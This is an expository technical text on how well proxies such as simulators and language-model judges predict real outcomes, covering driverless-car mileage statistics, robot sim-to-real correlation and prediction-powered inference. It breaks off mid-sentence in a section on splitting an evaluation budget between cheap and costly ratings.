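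Schultzberg then applied the method to 183 pairs of Upworthy headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, on a scale from 0 to 100. After correction for noise, the $R^2$ between the difference in ratings and the difference in clicks was 0.023. The threshold for approving a headline without an A/B test was 134 points, more than the scale allows, so every headline would have needed the test. Both the ratings and the clicks were fairly precise, so noise can't explain the result. A likelier explanation is that clarity isn't what made people click on Upworthy. When Persson and colleagues asked the same model to predict clicks, it at least got the direction of the question effect right.

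## How well do simulators predict what robots and vehicles do in the real world?

Simulators, unlike surrogate endpoints, are designed to reproduce the process that leads to an outcome, such as a car encountering traffic or a robot hand closing on a cup. No simulator reproduces it exactly, so developers need to know which of their conclusions also hold in the real world. Researchers have tested this for robot arms by running the same control software in simulation and on real machines. For vehicles, the outcomes that matter most are so rare that it is hard to collect the real-world data needed for the comparison.

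### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Let $p$ be the chance of a death per mile. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

A car with a death rate of $p$ per mile has a chance of $e^{-pn}$ of driving $n$ miles without a death. If this chance is 5%, evaluators who observe $n$ miles without a death can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$. Solving $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives $n = \ln 20 / p$, or about $3/p$. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles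 per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Such a record would show only that the cars were no worse than average. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. It would need that many because about 96 people would have to die before the uncertainty in the count fell to roughly 20%.

Real mileage is now close to the first of these figures. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published an analysis of more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about 2.4 deaths over that distance, which is too few for a comparison of deaths to show much either way yet. Waymo therefore compared more common events. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, 82% fewer in which an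 airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo's data page reports that its cars had 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 50. Even allowing for chance variation in such a small count, the reduction would be between roughly 82% and 99%. It is less certain that the human benchmark is fair, since it has to cover the same kinds of streets and include crashes that people don't report.

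Nobody can do the same calculation for most of Waymo's competitors. Companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from the American road-safety institute IIHS. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

Waymo also had to carry passengers for years to collect this evidence. It can't drive another 220 million miles before deciding whether to release a software update. In a simulator, engineers can run the new software through the same near-miss thousands of times in an afternoon, but the results are useful only if the simulated near-miss resembles a real one in the ways that matter.

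### Where simulation and reality come apart

Modern robots and cars rely on cameras, so a simulator's images have to resemble what those cameras would record in the real world. Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks that copy the setups of two real robot arms, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). They used it to test *policies*, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. One policy, Octo-Base, never picked up a drinks can when the simulated arm had its original colours. When the arm was recoloured to match photographs, the policy succeeded 29.3% of the time.

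This weakness turned out to be partly real. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance fell more than that of another policy, RT-1-X, as the simulator had predicted. But making a simulator look more realistic doesn't always help. In a test with three policies, the simulator ranked them less accurately when the researchers pasted in a real background and retextured the drawers, but not the arm, than when they corrected nothing. Correcting everything together improved the ranking. Li and colleagues suspect that mismatched scenes confuse the policies.

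Simulated physics is another source of error. When the researchers replayed recorded commands in simulation using the real robot's motor settings, the simulated hand missed the can. They had to search for settings that made the simulated arm follow the recorded path. Contact is harder to simulate, because success can depend on friction, weight and the exact shape of two surfaces. Li and colleagues found that plausible changes to mass and friction altered success rates by up to 15%, but the comparison between policies still held. However, their tasks mostly involved rigid objects and movements that left room for error. In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) adjusted the friction of some objects and of the gripper, because small mismatches can decide whether a robot stacks bowls or fits a ring onto a peg successfully.

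A driving simulator also needs other road users. The simplest method is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded drivers can't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the car behind will drive into it, although a human driver would probably have slowed down. Replay can also miss dangers, because a pedestrian who waited in the recording will always wait, even if the new software edges forward in a way that would have tempted them to cross. Engineers can replace the recordings with models of drivers who react, but the simulated crash rate then depends on how those models behave in emergencies, for which there is the least data.

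Finally, the system under test may be random. Octo chooses its movements partly by chance, so Li and colleagues averaged its simulated results over three runs with different random numbers. Real trials vary too. If a robot succeeds half the time, its success rate over ten trials will have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Even a perfect simulator would often appear wrong by that much, and better graphics or physics wouldn't reduce this apparent error.

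### How to measure agreement

Suppose researchers test $N$ policies. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated success rate. The most common measure of agreement is the *Pearson correlation*,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

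Developers often care more about choosing the better of two policies than about a straight line. Li and colleagues therefore proposed *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. For each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. If the order is right, the violation is zero. The researchers take the worst violation involving each policy and average over the policies:

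$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of 0 means the simulator ranks every pair of policies correctly. Misranking two policies adds little to the MMRV if they are almost equally good and a lot if one is much better.

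Here is an invented example with three policies.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The correlation is about 0.86, which many people would call strong. But the simulator ranks B above A, although A is 20 points better in reality, so a developer who trusted the simulator would choose the wrong policy. The worst violation is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, and the MMRV is the mean of these, 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13.

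The correlation is high mainly because C does much worse than the others in both tests. Without C, $r$ falls from 0.86 to −1. Researchers can therefore get a high correlation by including a few very weak policies, even if the simulator can't tell the good ones apart. Conversely, if all the policies are about equally good, small random differences between real trials can make $r$ low even for a useful simulator.

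Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are right. If a simulator gave 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15 for the three policies, half the real rates, $r$ would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. A developer could use this simulator to choose between the policies, but not to decide whether one is reliable enough to leave unsupervised. Researchers tested this difference between relative and absolute validity when they used alcohol to study driving simulators.

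*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for a surgical robot, built from a video-generating model. From an image of the operating area and the robot's planned movements, the simulator generates the frames that should follow. The researchers tested three policies, each at two stages of training, on four tasks, including passing a needle between grippers and tying a knot. Each policy attempted each task ten times on the real robot, and the simulated attempts started from the same first images.

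The correlation over the 24 pairs of success rates was 0.72, but the simulated rates were on average 14 points too high. In some generated videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. An earlier version of the simulator, trained only on recordings of successful attempts, gave success rates that were 32.5 points too high. Its average MMRV was 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the better version, so MMRV alone would barely have shown the difference.

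If a simulator's error is consistent, evaluators can estimate it from paired simulated and real results and subtract it, which is the idea behind methods such as SureSim and Sim2Val. If the error varies from one policy to the next, the simulator may also rank the policies incorrectly.

### What SIMPLER showed

Li and colleagues made their main comparison with six robot policies on the Google Robot, a wheeled robot with one arm. Three were versions of RT-1 from the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and the end. The others were RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base. For each policy, they planned 75 real attempts to pick up a can, 60 to move one object near another and 54 to open or close a drawer. Including a second robot, the project covered about 1,500 episodes.

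The simulator's correlation with real success averaged 0.92 over the three tasks, and its MMRV averaged 0.056. The researchers also tried a common test that takes fewer resources, which measures how closely a policy's movements match those in recorded demonstrations. Its correlation with real success was only 0.31, and its MMRV was 0.375. The simulator was therefore a much better guide for choosing a policy than the test developers might otherwise have used.

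The six policies had very different success rates, which made a high correlation easier to achieve. The fully trained RT-1 picked up the can in 85% of real attempts, while the version from the beginning of training did so in 13%. In the drawer tests, the operators stopped testing that early version after two attempts because they feared it would damage the robot, and the researchers recorded its success rate as zero.

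Results from an alternative version of SIMPLER show how little we can learn about the best policies from a high correlation. In this version, the researchers varied the lighting, background and table and averaged the results, instead of trying to match the real scene. The correlation was 0.96 for picking up the can.

| Policy | Real success (75 attempts) | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% trained | 92.0% | 81.3% |
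| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 49.0% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 0.6% |

The simulator ranked the top three policies in the reverse of their real-world order. This may not be a flaw in the simulator, because the best and third-best differ by only five successes in 75 real attempts, which could easily be luck. Still, a developer trying to improve a good policy usually has to choose between policies this close. The simulated success rates were also off by different amounts. RT-1-X and Octo-Base did 27 and 29 points better in reality than in simulation, while the fully trained RT-1 did slightly worse, so subtracting one constant error from every policy would not correct the results.

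### MolmoSpaces and RoboArena

SIMPLER copied a few particular scenes. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) instead tried to cover the variety of real buildings, with more than 230,000 simulated indoor environments and 130,000 objects. They took most of their real-world results from RoboArena, a project in which different laboratories test robot policies on their own equipment, so the real and simulated scenes didn't match. They tested whether average performance over many simulated rooms predicts average performance over many real ones, which is closer to what the buyer of a household robot would want to know.

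For picking up objects, the correlation with 752 RoboArena trials was 0.96. The *Spearman rank correlation*, which applies the Pearson formula to the policies' ranks, was 0.98. Kim and colleagues don't give the number of policies when they discuss this result, but there were probably at least eight, which would be more than in most such comparisons. With seven policies and no ties, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.96. For opening and closing drawers, cupboards and appliances, there were fewer real trials, and the correlations were still positive but much less certain.

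The 0.96 doesn't mean the success rates matched. RoboArena's evaluators gave partial credit for incomplete attempts, whereas a simulated attempt counted as a success if the robot lifted the object at least a centimetre.

The wording of instructions also affected the comparison between policies. π0 and its successor π0.5 were 14 points apart under some wordings of the instruction to pick something up, but less than a point apart under wordings that were common in the robots' training data. Depending on the wording, a developer could conclude that the new policy was a major improvement or no improvement at all. To find out which is right, the developer would need a sample of what users say to their robots, which better simulator physics could not replace.

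Papers on other recent simulators report similar correlations, but from less data than readers might assume. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of real scenes from short videos and found an average correlation of 0.91 and an MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks. They tested five policies on the four easier tasks but only three on the harder ones. With three policies, a correlation above 0.9 would arise by chance about one time in seven even if simulated and real results were unrelated.

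Xiao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.89 between simulated and real results for four ways of teaching robots from videos of people. They pooled the results from four tasks, some much harder than others, so part of that correlation shows only that threading a ring onto a peg was harder than putting a mug on a plate both in simulation and in reality. They also trained separate policies for the simulator and the real robot, so they were testing whether the better teaching method in simulation is also better in reality. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how any single policy will behave when a developer moves it between the simulator and the real robot.

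### A direct comparison of simulators

These correlations come from different policies, tasks and robots, so they can't show which simulator is best. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) is more informative because it compares three simulators against the same real results. The researchers tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn images and written instructions into movements.

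The researchers made the tasks harder in four ways. They changed the lighting or blurred the image, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, or substituted objects the robot hadn't handled before. They calculated the agreement separately for each kind of change and averaged the results.

| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER (three kinds of change) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
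| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER's correlation with real-world results was 0.92 in 2024 and 0.40 here. The policies, tasks and real robot were all different, so the second result doesn't refute the first. But a laboratory adopting SIMPLER for a new robot can't assume that the 0.92 correlation will hold.

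The averages also hide large differences between test conditions. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking was unrelated to the real-world ranking when they changed the lighting or blurred the image.

All these figures have substantial sampling error. Each real success rate comes from about 45 attempts, five on each of nine tasks, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of around 7 points. A random ordering of five policies would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Averaging over four kinds of change helps less than averaging over independent experiments would, because the same five policies appear in each. There is reasonable evidence that REALM is better than SIMPLER on these tasks, but REALM's lead over VLA-Arena could be due to chance.

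The researchers also asked whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. For each policy, they scored the least damaging kind of change as 0 and the most damaging as 1. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects averaged 1.00, moved objects 0.68, reworded instructions 0.24 and visual changes 0.01. The order was the same in REALM, with averages of 1.00, 0.64, 0.47 and 0.00. In VLA-Arena, moved objects were the most damaging, at 1.00, and unfamiliar objects averaged only 0.30, so a developer using it might work on the wrong problem. But each simulator had its own unfamiliar objects, so part of this difference may come from the choice of objects rather than the simulator's accuracy.

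Agreement improved when the researchers *fine-tuned* the policies, training them briefly inside REALM before testing them there. Fine-tuning helps a policy get used to the simulator's graphics and physics. Without it, a low simulated score could mean that the policy is bad or only that it has never seen computer-generated images. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, REALM was worse at showing which changes hurt the policies than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks and ignore things like the wording of the instruction.

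This fine-tuning is meant to make the test more accurate, not to raise scores. On some tasks, policies did worse in simulation afterwards, but overall agreement with reality improved. Ranawaka and colleagues also found evidence that fine-tuning matters. They tested policies without it in PolaRiS, a rival simulator whose creators recommend a little fine-tuning, and the correlation between simulated and real results was more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's.

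There are two reasons to treat the improvement from 0.79 to 0.88 with caution. The researchers compared several amounts of fine-tuning using the same real results they used to report the agreement, so the best amount may look better than it would on new policies. Fine-tuning also changes the policy, and some policies may benefit more than others. A developer using this method should choose the number of demonstrations on one set of policies and check the agreement on another.

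### How European regulators check a driving simulator

Robotics researchers can repeat a failed grasp dozens of times, but vehicle regulators have to decide whether to trust simulations of events that they can stage only occasionally or can't stage safely at all. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let manufacturers use simulated tests as evidence only after they show that the simulator is credible.

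The manufacturer first describes the simulator's intended use and limits. A simulator might be suitable for motorway driving in dry weather but not for snow. The manufacturer also documents where its data came from, which software versions it used and whether its staff have the necessary experience. It then assesses how much harm a wrong simulation could do and how heavily the safety case relies on the simulation. A simulation that replaces a physical test needs stronger evidence than one that engineers use only to decide what to test on a track.

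The next step is *verification*, which checks whether the software correctly solves the equations its designers intended. Engineers look for programming mistakes and numerical errors. They also vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most, and therefore which to measure carefully. If a small difference in tyre friction changes whether the simulated car stops in time, they need to measure the friction accurately.

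*Validation* then compares the simulator with the physical world. The manufacturer chooses scenarios, the quantities to compare and a statistical measure of how closely they must agree. To test how the automated vehicle responds when a car cuts in on a motorway, engineers might drive it through cut-ins on a track and record its speed, when it starts to brake and the smallest gap between the two cars. They then run the same cut-ins in simulation and compare the records. They may also test parts of the simulator separately, for instance by checking whether the simulated radar detects the other car at the same distance as the real one.

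Comparing the whole course of events is a stricter test of a simulator than comparing only the outcome. A simulated car could avoid a collision because two errors cancel out, such as brakes that are too strong and a radar that detects the other car too late. The same errors might not cancel out in a different scenario.

The manufacturer must also estimate the remaining uncertainty and allow for it. If the simulated gap was up to 0.8 metres larger than the real one in the track tests, the manufacturer could subtract 0.8 metres from every simulated gap before deciding whether the car passes. This only protects against errors no larger than those found in the track tests, so those tests need to include some of the difficult cases.

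Finally, the approval authority or a testing organisation working for it reviews the documents and can run its own tests to compare with the simulator's output. If the results differ too much, it can ask the manufacturer to explain the difference and to repeat the physical tests, the simulated ones or both. This independent check matters because the manufacturer chose the original scenarios and has an interest in the result.

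The regulation doesn't set one level of agreement that every simulator must reach. A single threshold would make little sense, since an error of half a metre is trivial when a car follows another at a distance but serious when it passes a cyclist. Without one, the quality of the check depends on whether the authority has enough expertise to challenge the manufacturer's choices. Engineers also can't validate some of the scenarios they most need to simulate. Track tests can show that the simulator models braking and radar accurately, but not how a frightened human driver will swerve. Manufacturers must therefore also test the vehicle physically and report safety-related events once it is in service, when crashes and near-misses can reveal errors that the track tests missed.

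## How can a few expensive results correct many cheap ones?

Engineers who subtract 0.8 metres from every simulated gap protect themselves against the largest error they saw on the track. Many evaluators need only an average, such as the share of grasps a robot completes or the share of a chatbot's answers that experts would accept, and they can use a less wasteful correction. They estimate the proxy's average error from a small random sample of paired results and subtract it from the average of a much larger number of proxy results. The corrected figure is right on average even if the proxy is badly biased. How well the proxy predicts individual cases determines whether the corrected figure is also more precise than the reference results alone.

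### Building the estimate

Suppose a laboratory wants to know a robot's real success rate over a large collection of kitchen scenes. It picks 100 scenes at random and runs the robot in each of them, once in reality and once in simulation. The invented results are:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 58 | 3 |
| Real failure | 14 | 25 |

The robot succeeds in 61% of these scenes in reality and 72% in simulation, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 11 points. The laboratory then simulates another 900 random scenes and gets a success rate of 70%. Its corrected estimate of the real rate is 70 − 11 = 59%.

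The simulated robot did 2 points better in the 100 paired scenes than in the other 900, which suggests that the paired scenes happened to be slightly easy. The correction can therefore also be seen as lowering the real robot's measured success rate by those 2 points, from 61% to 59%.

In symbols, let $F_i$ be the reference result and $G_i$ the proxy result in paired case $i$, and let $G'_j$ be the proxy result in extra case $j$. With $n$ pairs and $k$ extra cases, the estimate is

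$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (F_i - G_i).$$

If the laboratory repeated the exercise many times with new random scenes, the first term would average $\mu_G$, the proxy's true mean. The second would average $\mu_F - \mu_G$, the difference between the true means, so the sum would average $\mu_F$, the quantity the laboratory wants to estimate. The proxy's bias is in both terms and cancels, however large it is. Even a simulator that produced random numbers would leave the estimate unbiased, though noisier. This holds only if the paired cases and the extra cases are random samples from the same population.

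Researchers in several fields have arrived at this estimate independently. It is called the *difference estimator* in survey sampling and the method of *control variates* in random simulation. A control variate is a quantity that correlates with the one of interest and has a known average, so researchers can tell when a sample is unusually high or low and adjust for it. Here the proxy's average is not known exactly, so the extra cases are used to estimate it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea for machine-learning predictions. It extends the method from averages to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and shows how to compute confidence intervals without assuming anything about how good the predictions are.

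### How much weight should the proxy get?

The correction above gives the proxy full weight, which can make the estimate worse. The corrected estimate has variance $\text{Var}(F-G)/n + \text{Var}(G)/k$, compared with $\text{Var}(F)/n$ for the reference results alone. If proxy and reference results have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, then $\text{Var}(F-G) = 2(1-\rho)\text{Var}(F)$. When $\rho$ is below 0.5, this is larger than $\text{Var}(F)$, so the laboratory would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

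A weight $\beta$ solves this problem:

$$\hat\mu_\beta = \bar F + \beta\,(\bar G' - \bar G),$$

where $\bar F$ and $\bar G$ are the averages over the pairs and $\bar G'$ is the average over the extra cases. Setting $\beta$ to 0 ignores the proxy, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimate. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a version of prediction-powered inference that picks the weight automatically from the data.

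Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight for combining real and simulated tests:

$$\beta^* = \frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(F,G)}{\text{Var}(G)}.$$

For the kitchen robot, $\beta^*$ is about 0.63, so the estimate is 61 − 0.63 × 2 ≈ 59.7%. The standard error is 4.9 percentage points with the real results alone, 4.3 with full weight and 3.9 with the best weight.

At the best weight, the variance is

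$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F).$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $k$ the number of extra proxy results, $\rho$ the correlation between proxy and reference results across cases, and $\text{Var}(F)$ the variance of the reference results from case to case. The factor in brackets shows how much the proxy helps. With 100 pairs, 900 extra proxy results and a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.271, so the 100 pairs are then as informative as 100/0.271 ≈ 369 reference tests.

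| Correlation | Worth of 100 pairs with 100 extra proxy results | With 900 extra | With unlimited extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 168 tests | 369 tests | 526 tests |
| 0.6 | 122 tests | 148 tests | 156 tests |
| 0.3 | 105 tests | 109 tests | 110 tests |

The last column is an upper limit, because as $k$ grows the variance approaches $(1-\rho^2)\text{Var}(F)/n$, and only more pairs or a better proxy can reduce it further. At a correlation of 0.6, a laboratory that has already simulated 900 extra scenes could simulate a million more and gain the equivalent of only eight real tests. For each pair to be worth two reference tests, the correlation must be at least 0.71. For it to be worth ten, the correlation must be at least 0.95.

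This correlation is across individual cases for a single policy, whereas those in the previous section were between policies' average success rates. It measures how well the simulator predicts which scenes this robot will succeed in. A simulator could rank six policies perfectly and still fail to predict which cups a given policy will drop. Such a simulator would be useful for choosing a policy but nearly useless for estimating a policy's success rate more precisely.

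### Results from cars and robots

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving. Their simulator reconstructs recorded drives, so they could pair each real event with a simulated one under the same driving software. They had 138 pairs from intersections and simulated another 781 events. For each event, they measured how close the car came to another vehicle. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the simulations reduced the variance of the estimated average distance by 82.9%. Without the simulations, they would have needed 807 real events for an equally precise estimate.

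That is close to the best possible result. With a perfect proxy, each simulated event would be as informative as a real one, and the 138 pairs would be worth 138 + 781 = 919 real events. Such a high correlation is probably easier to get for distances than for most outcomes. If the simulator puts the other cars where they were in the recording and the software steers along nearly the same path, the smallest simulated distance will be close to the real one.

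The reference evaluation can also be a simulation. Luo and colleagues used a cheap simulator, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths, to help estimate the results of an expensive one, in which other vehicles react. For scenes near long vehicles, the two simulators' results on one measure of driving error had a correlation of 0.79. About 350 paired runs of both simulators, plus 1,669 extra runs of the cheap one, estimated the expensive simulator's results as well as 715 runs of the expensive one alone.

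Their third test measured how closely a four-legged robot kept to its commanded speed, using 200 paired trials and 400 extra simulations. At first, the correlation between simulated and real error was only 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance by just 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. On the other pairs, this prediction had a correlation of 0.62 with the real error. By their formula, 145 pairs would now match 200 real trials, a gain they describe as worth 38% more real tests. But that leaves out the 50 pairs used for training, which bring the total to 195 real trials instead of 200.

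Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) reported more typical results with a robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, uses prediction-powered inference with full weight on the simulator. They had trained one policy only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. For each comparison, they drew 60 objects from a collection of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items. The arm tried each object from five starting positions and got partial credit for incomplete attempts. A simulated arm tried a digital copy of each object from nearly the same positions. The researchers then added up to 700 simulated objects from an existing library.

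The correlation between an object's real and simulated scores averaged 0.72. The 90% confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.187 wide with real trials alone and 0.16 with SureSim. Getting an interval that narrow with real trials alone would have taken about 80 objects, so SureSim saved a little over 25% of the robot trials. For π0, a general-purpose policy, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim saved just over 20%.

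When the researchers tested π0 from only the three easiest starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim saved nothing. The robot's average score was 0.98, so there was little variation to predict. The real scores had a variance of 0.014 and the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, so correcting with the simulator at full weight added noise. The correlation can fall like this without the simulator becoming less realistic. Its average score in these trials was 0.93, only 5 points too low, but it couldn't predict which few attempts would fail.

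### Trouble with small samples

A weight close to zero would have protected SureSim in that last test, but evaluators have to estimate the weight from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what this costs. If the results follow a normal distribution and there are plenty of extra proxy results, an estimated weight improves on the reference results alone only if the size of the correlation exceeds

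$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

The correlation has to be above 0.24 with 20 pairs, or above 0.10 with 100 pairs, to reduce the variance. If it is lower, the variance rises only slightly, by about 5% with 20 pairs and a proxy that is pure noise.

Worse, the evaluator may not notice when the estimate has become less precise. Mani and colleagues show that a standard way of calculating the uncertainty, which treats the estimated weight as if it were known in advance, always gives a narrower interval than the reference results alone, even when the estimate is less precise. They tested this on a dataset with predictions from AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The correlation was 0.81, far above the threshold, but with 20 pairs the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the 20 reference results alone.

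The usual remedy is *cross-fitting*. The evaluator splits the pairs into two halves, estimates the weight on one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This removes the bias and makes the intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately. But each weight comes from half as many pairs, so with 20 pairs the correlation has to exceed 0.35 before the proxy helps.

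Badithela and colleagues object to Sim2Val's intervals on similar grounds. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the pairs and put it into Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an estimate with a given variance can land far from the truth. The limit holds only if the variance is correct or too high. An estimate from a few pairs can easily be too low, in which case the interval is too narrow and the evaluator can't tell. Badithela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known average. With 100 pairs and a high correlation, Sim2Val's intervals missed the true average more often than they should have as the number of extra proxy results grew. This happened mostly in the settings where those intervals were narrower than SureSim's.

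SureSim's intervals are valid for any sample size, as long as the sampling is random and the scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1. This guarantee makes the intervals wider. Under the variance formula, 60 pairs and 700 simulations with a correlation of 0.72 should be as informative as about 115 real objects, but SureSim's interval was only as good as one from about 80. SureSim also can't handle a measure with no upper limit, such as the distance to the nearest car, unless the evaluator sets one. For a quick comparison between two prototypes, an approximate interval is probably good enough. For a safety claim that needs 99.99% confidence, Chebyshev's inequality gives intervals too wide to be useful, about 32 times as wide as at 90% confidence, while SureSim's grow much more slowly.

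The variance formula can also help check other people's results. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used prediction-powered inference to estimate how often the policy π0.5 succeeded at a delicate grasping task. Three sets of 20 real trials gave success rates between 55% and 75%. Correcting these estimates with simulated trials reduced the standard deviation across the three sets from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points. One estimate rose from 55% to 66%, close to the 65% from a larger real sample.

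The paired results don't support such a large improvement. Simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, which implies a correlation of only about 0.32. At that correlation, even unlimited simulation with the best weight would reduce the standard deviation by only about 5%, and giving the simulation full weight would increase it. Three estimates are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and these three were probably close together by luck.

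### Human ratings and model ratings

Companies that test chatbots often ask a language model, called a *judge*, to grade the answers, because human raters are slow and expensive. The human ratings are the reference evaluation and the judge's ratings are the proxy, so all the formulas above apply. But developers usually want to compare several chatbots, and they are tempted to use one chatbot's human ratings to correct the judge's ratings of another.

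Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. The shortcut relies on a different correction, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the estimated share of correct answers is

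$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose chatbot A is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 72% of A's answers, and the formula gives (0.72 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 70%, which is A's true accuracy.

Chatbot B is right only 60% of the time, but its mistakes are more persuasive. The judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, or 81% overall. If the developer reuses A's values of $q_0$ and $q_1$, the formula gives (0.81 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 85%. B now appears to be 15 points better than A, although it is 10 points worse. The correction increased B's false lead from 9 points in the raw ratings to 15 because it divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which gets smaller as the judge gets worse.

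Fiedler found such a reversal with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. In one subject, a correction shared between the models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. With Mistral Large as the judge, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a judge that guesses at random, was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. In mathematics, the values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference with an estimated weight and separate human ratings for each model was much more reliable. A developer therefore needs some human ratings for every model, if only to check that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them.

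Sometimes the developer needs a decision instead of an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a statistical test that uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects answers. The test then accounts for both error rates when limiting the risk of a false positive.

Developers also have to keep the ratings they use to improve the judge separate from the ones they use to correct it. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call using the same ratings for both "double-dipping". A judge trained on a set of human ratings will make smaller errors on those ratings than on new ones, so the confidence interval will be too narrow. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with house prices predicted from satellite images, but a company has the same problem if it adjusts its judge's instructions until the judge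 agrees with its only 200 human ratings.

### Splitting a budget between cheap and costly ratings

So far the numbers of pairs and extra cases have been fixed. A developer with a fixed budget can choose them. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, assume that a cheap rater scores every case and an expensive rater scores a random share $p$ of them. Let $c_G$ and $c_F$ be the cost of a cheap and an expensive rating, and let $D$ be the average squared difference between the two. For yes-or-no ratings, $D$ is simply how often the raters disagree. The best share is

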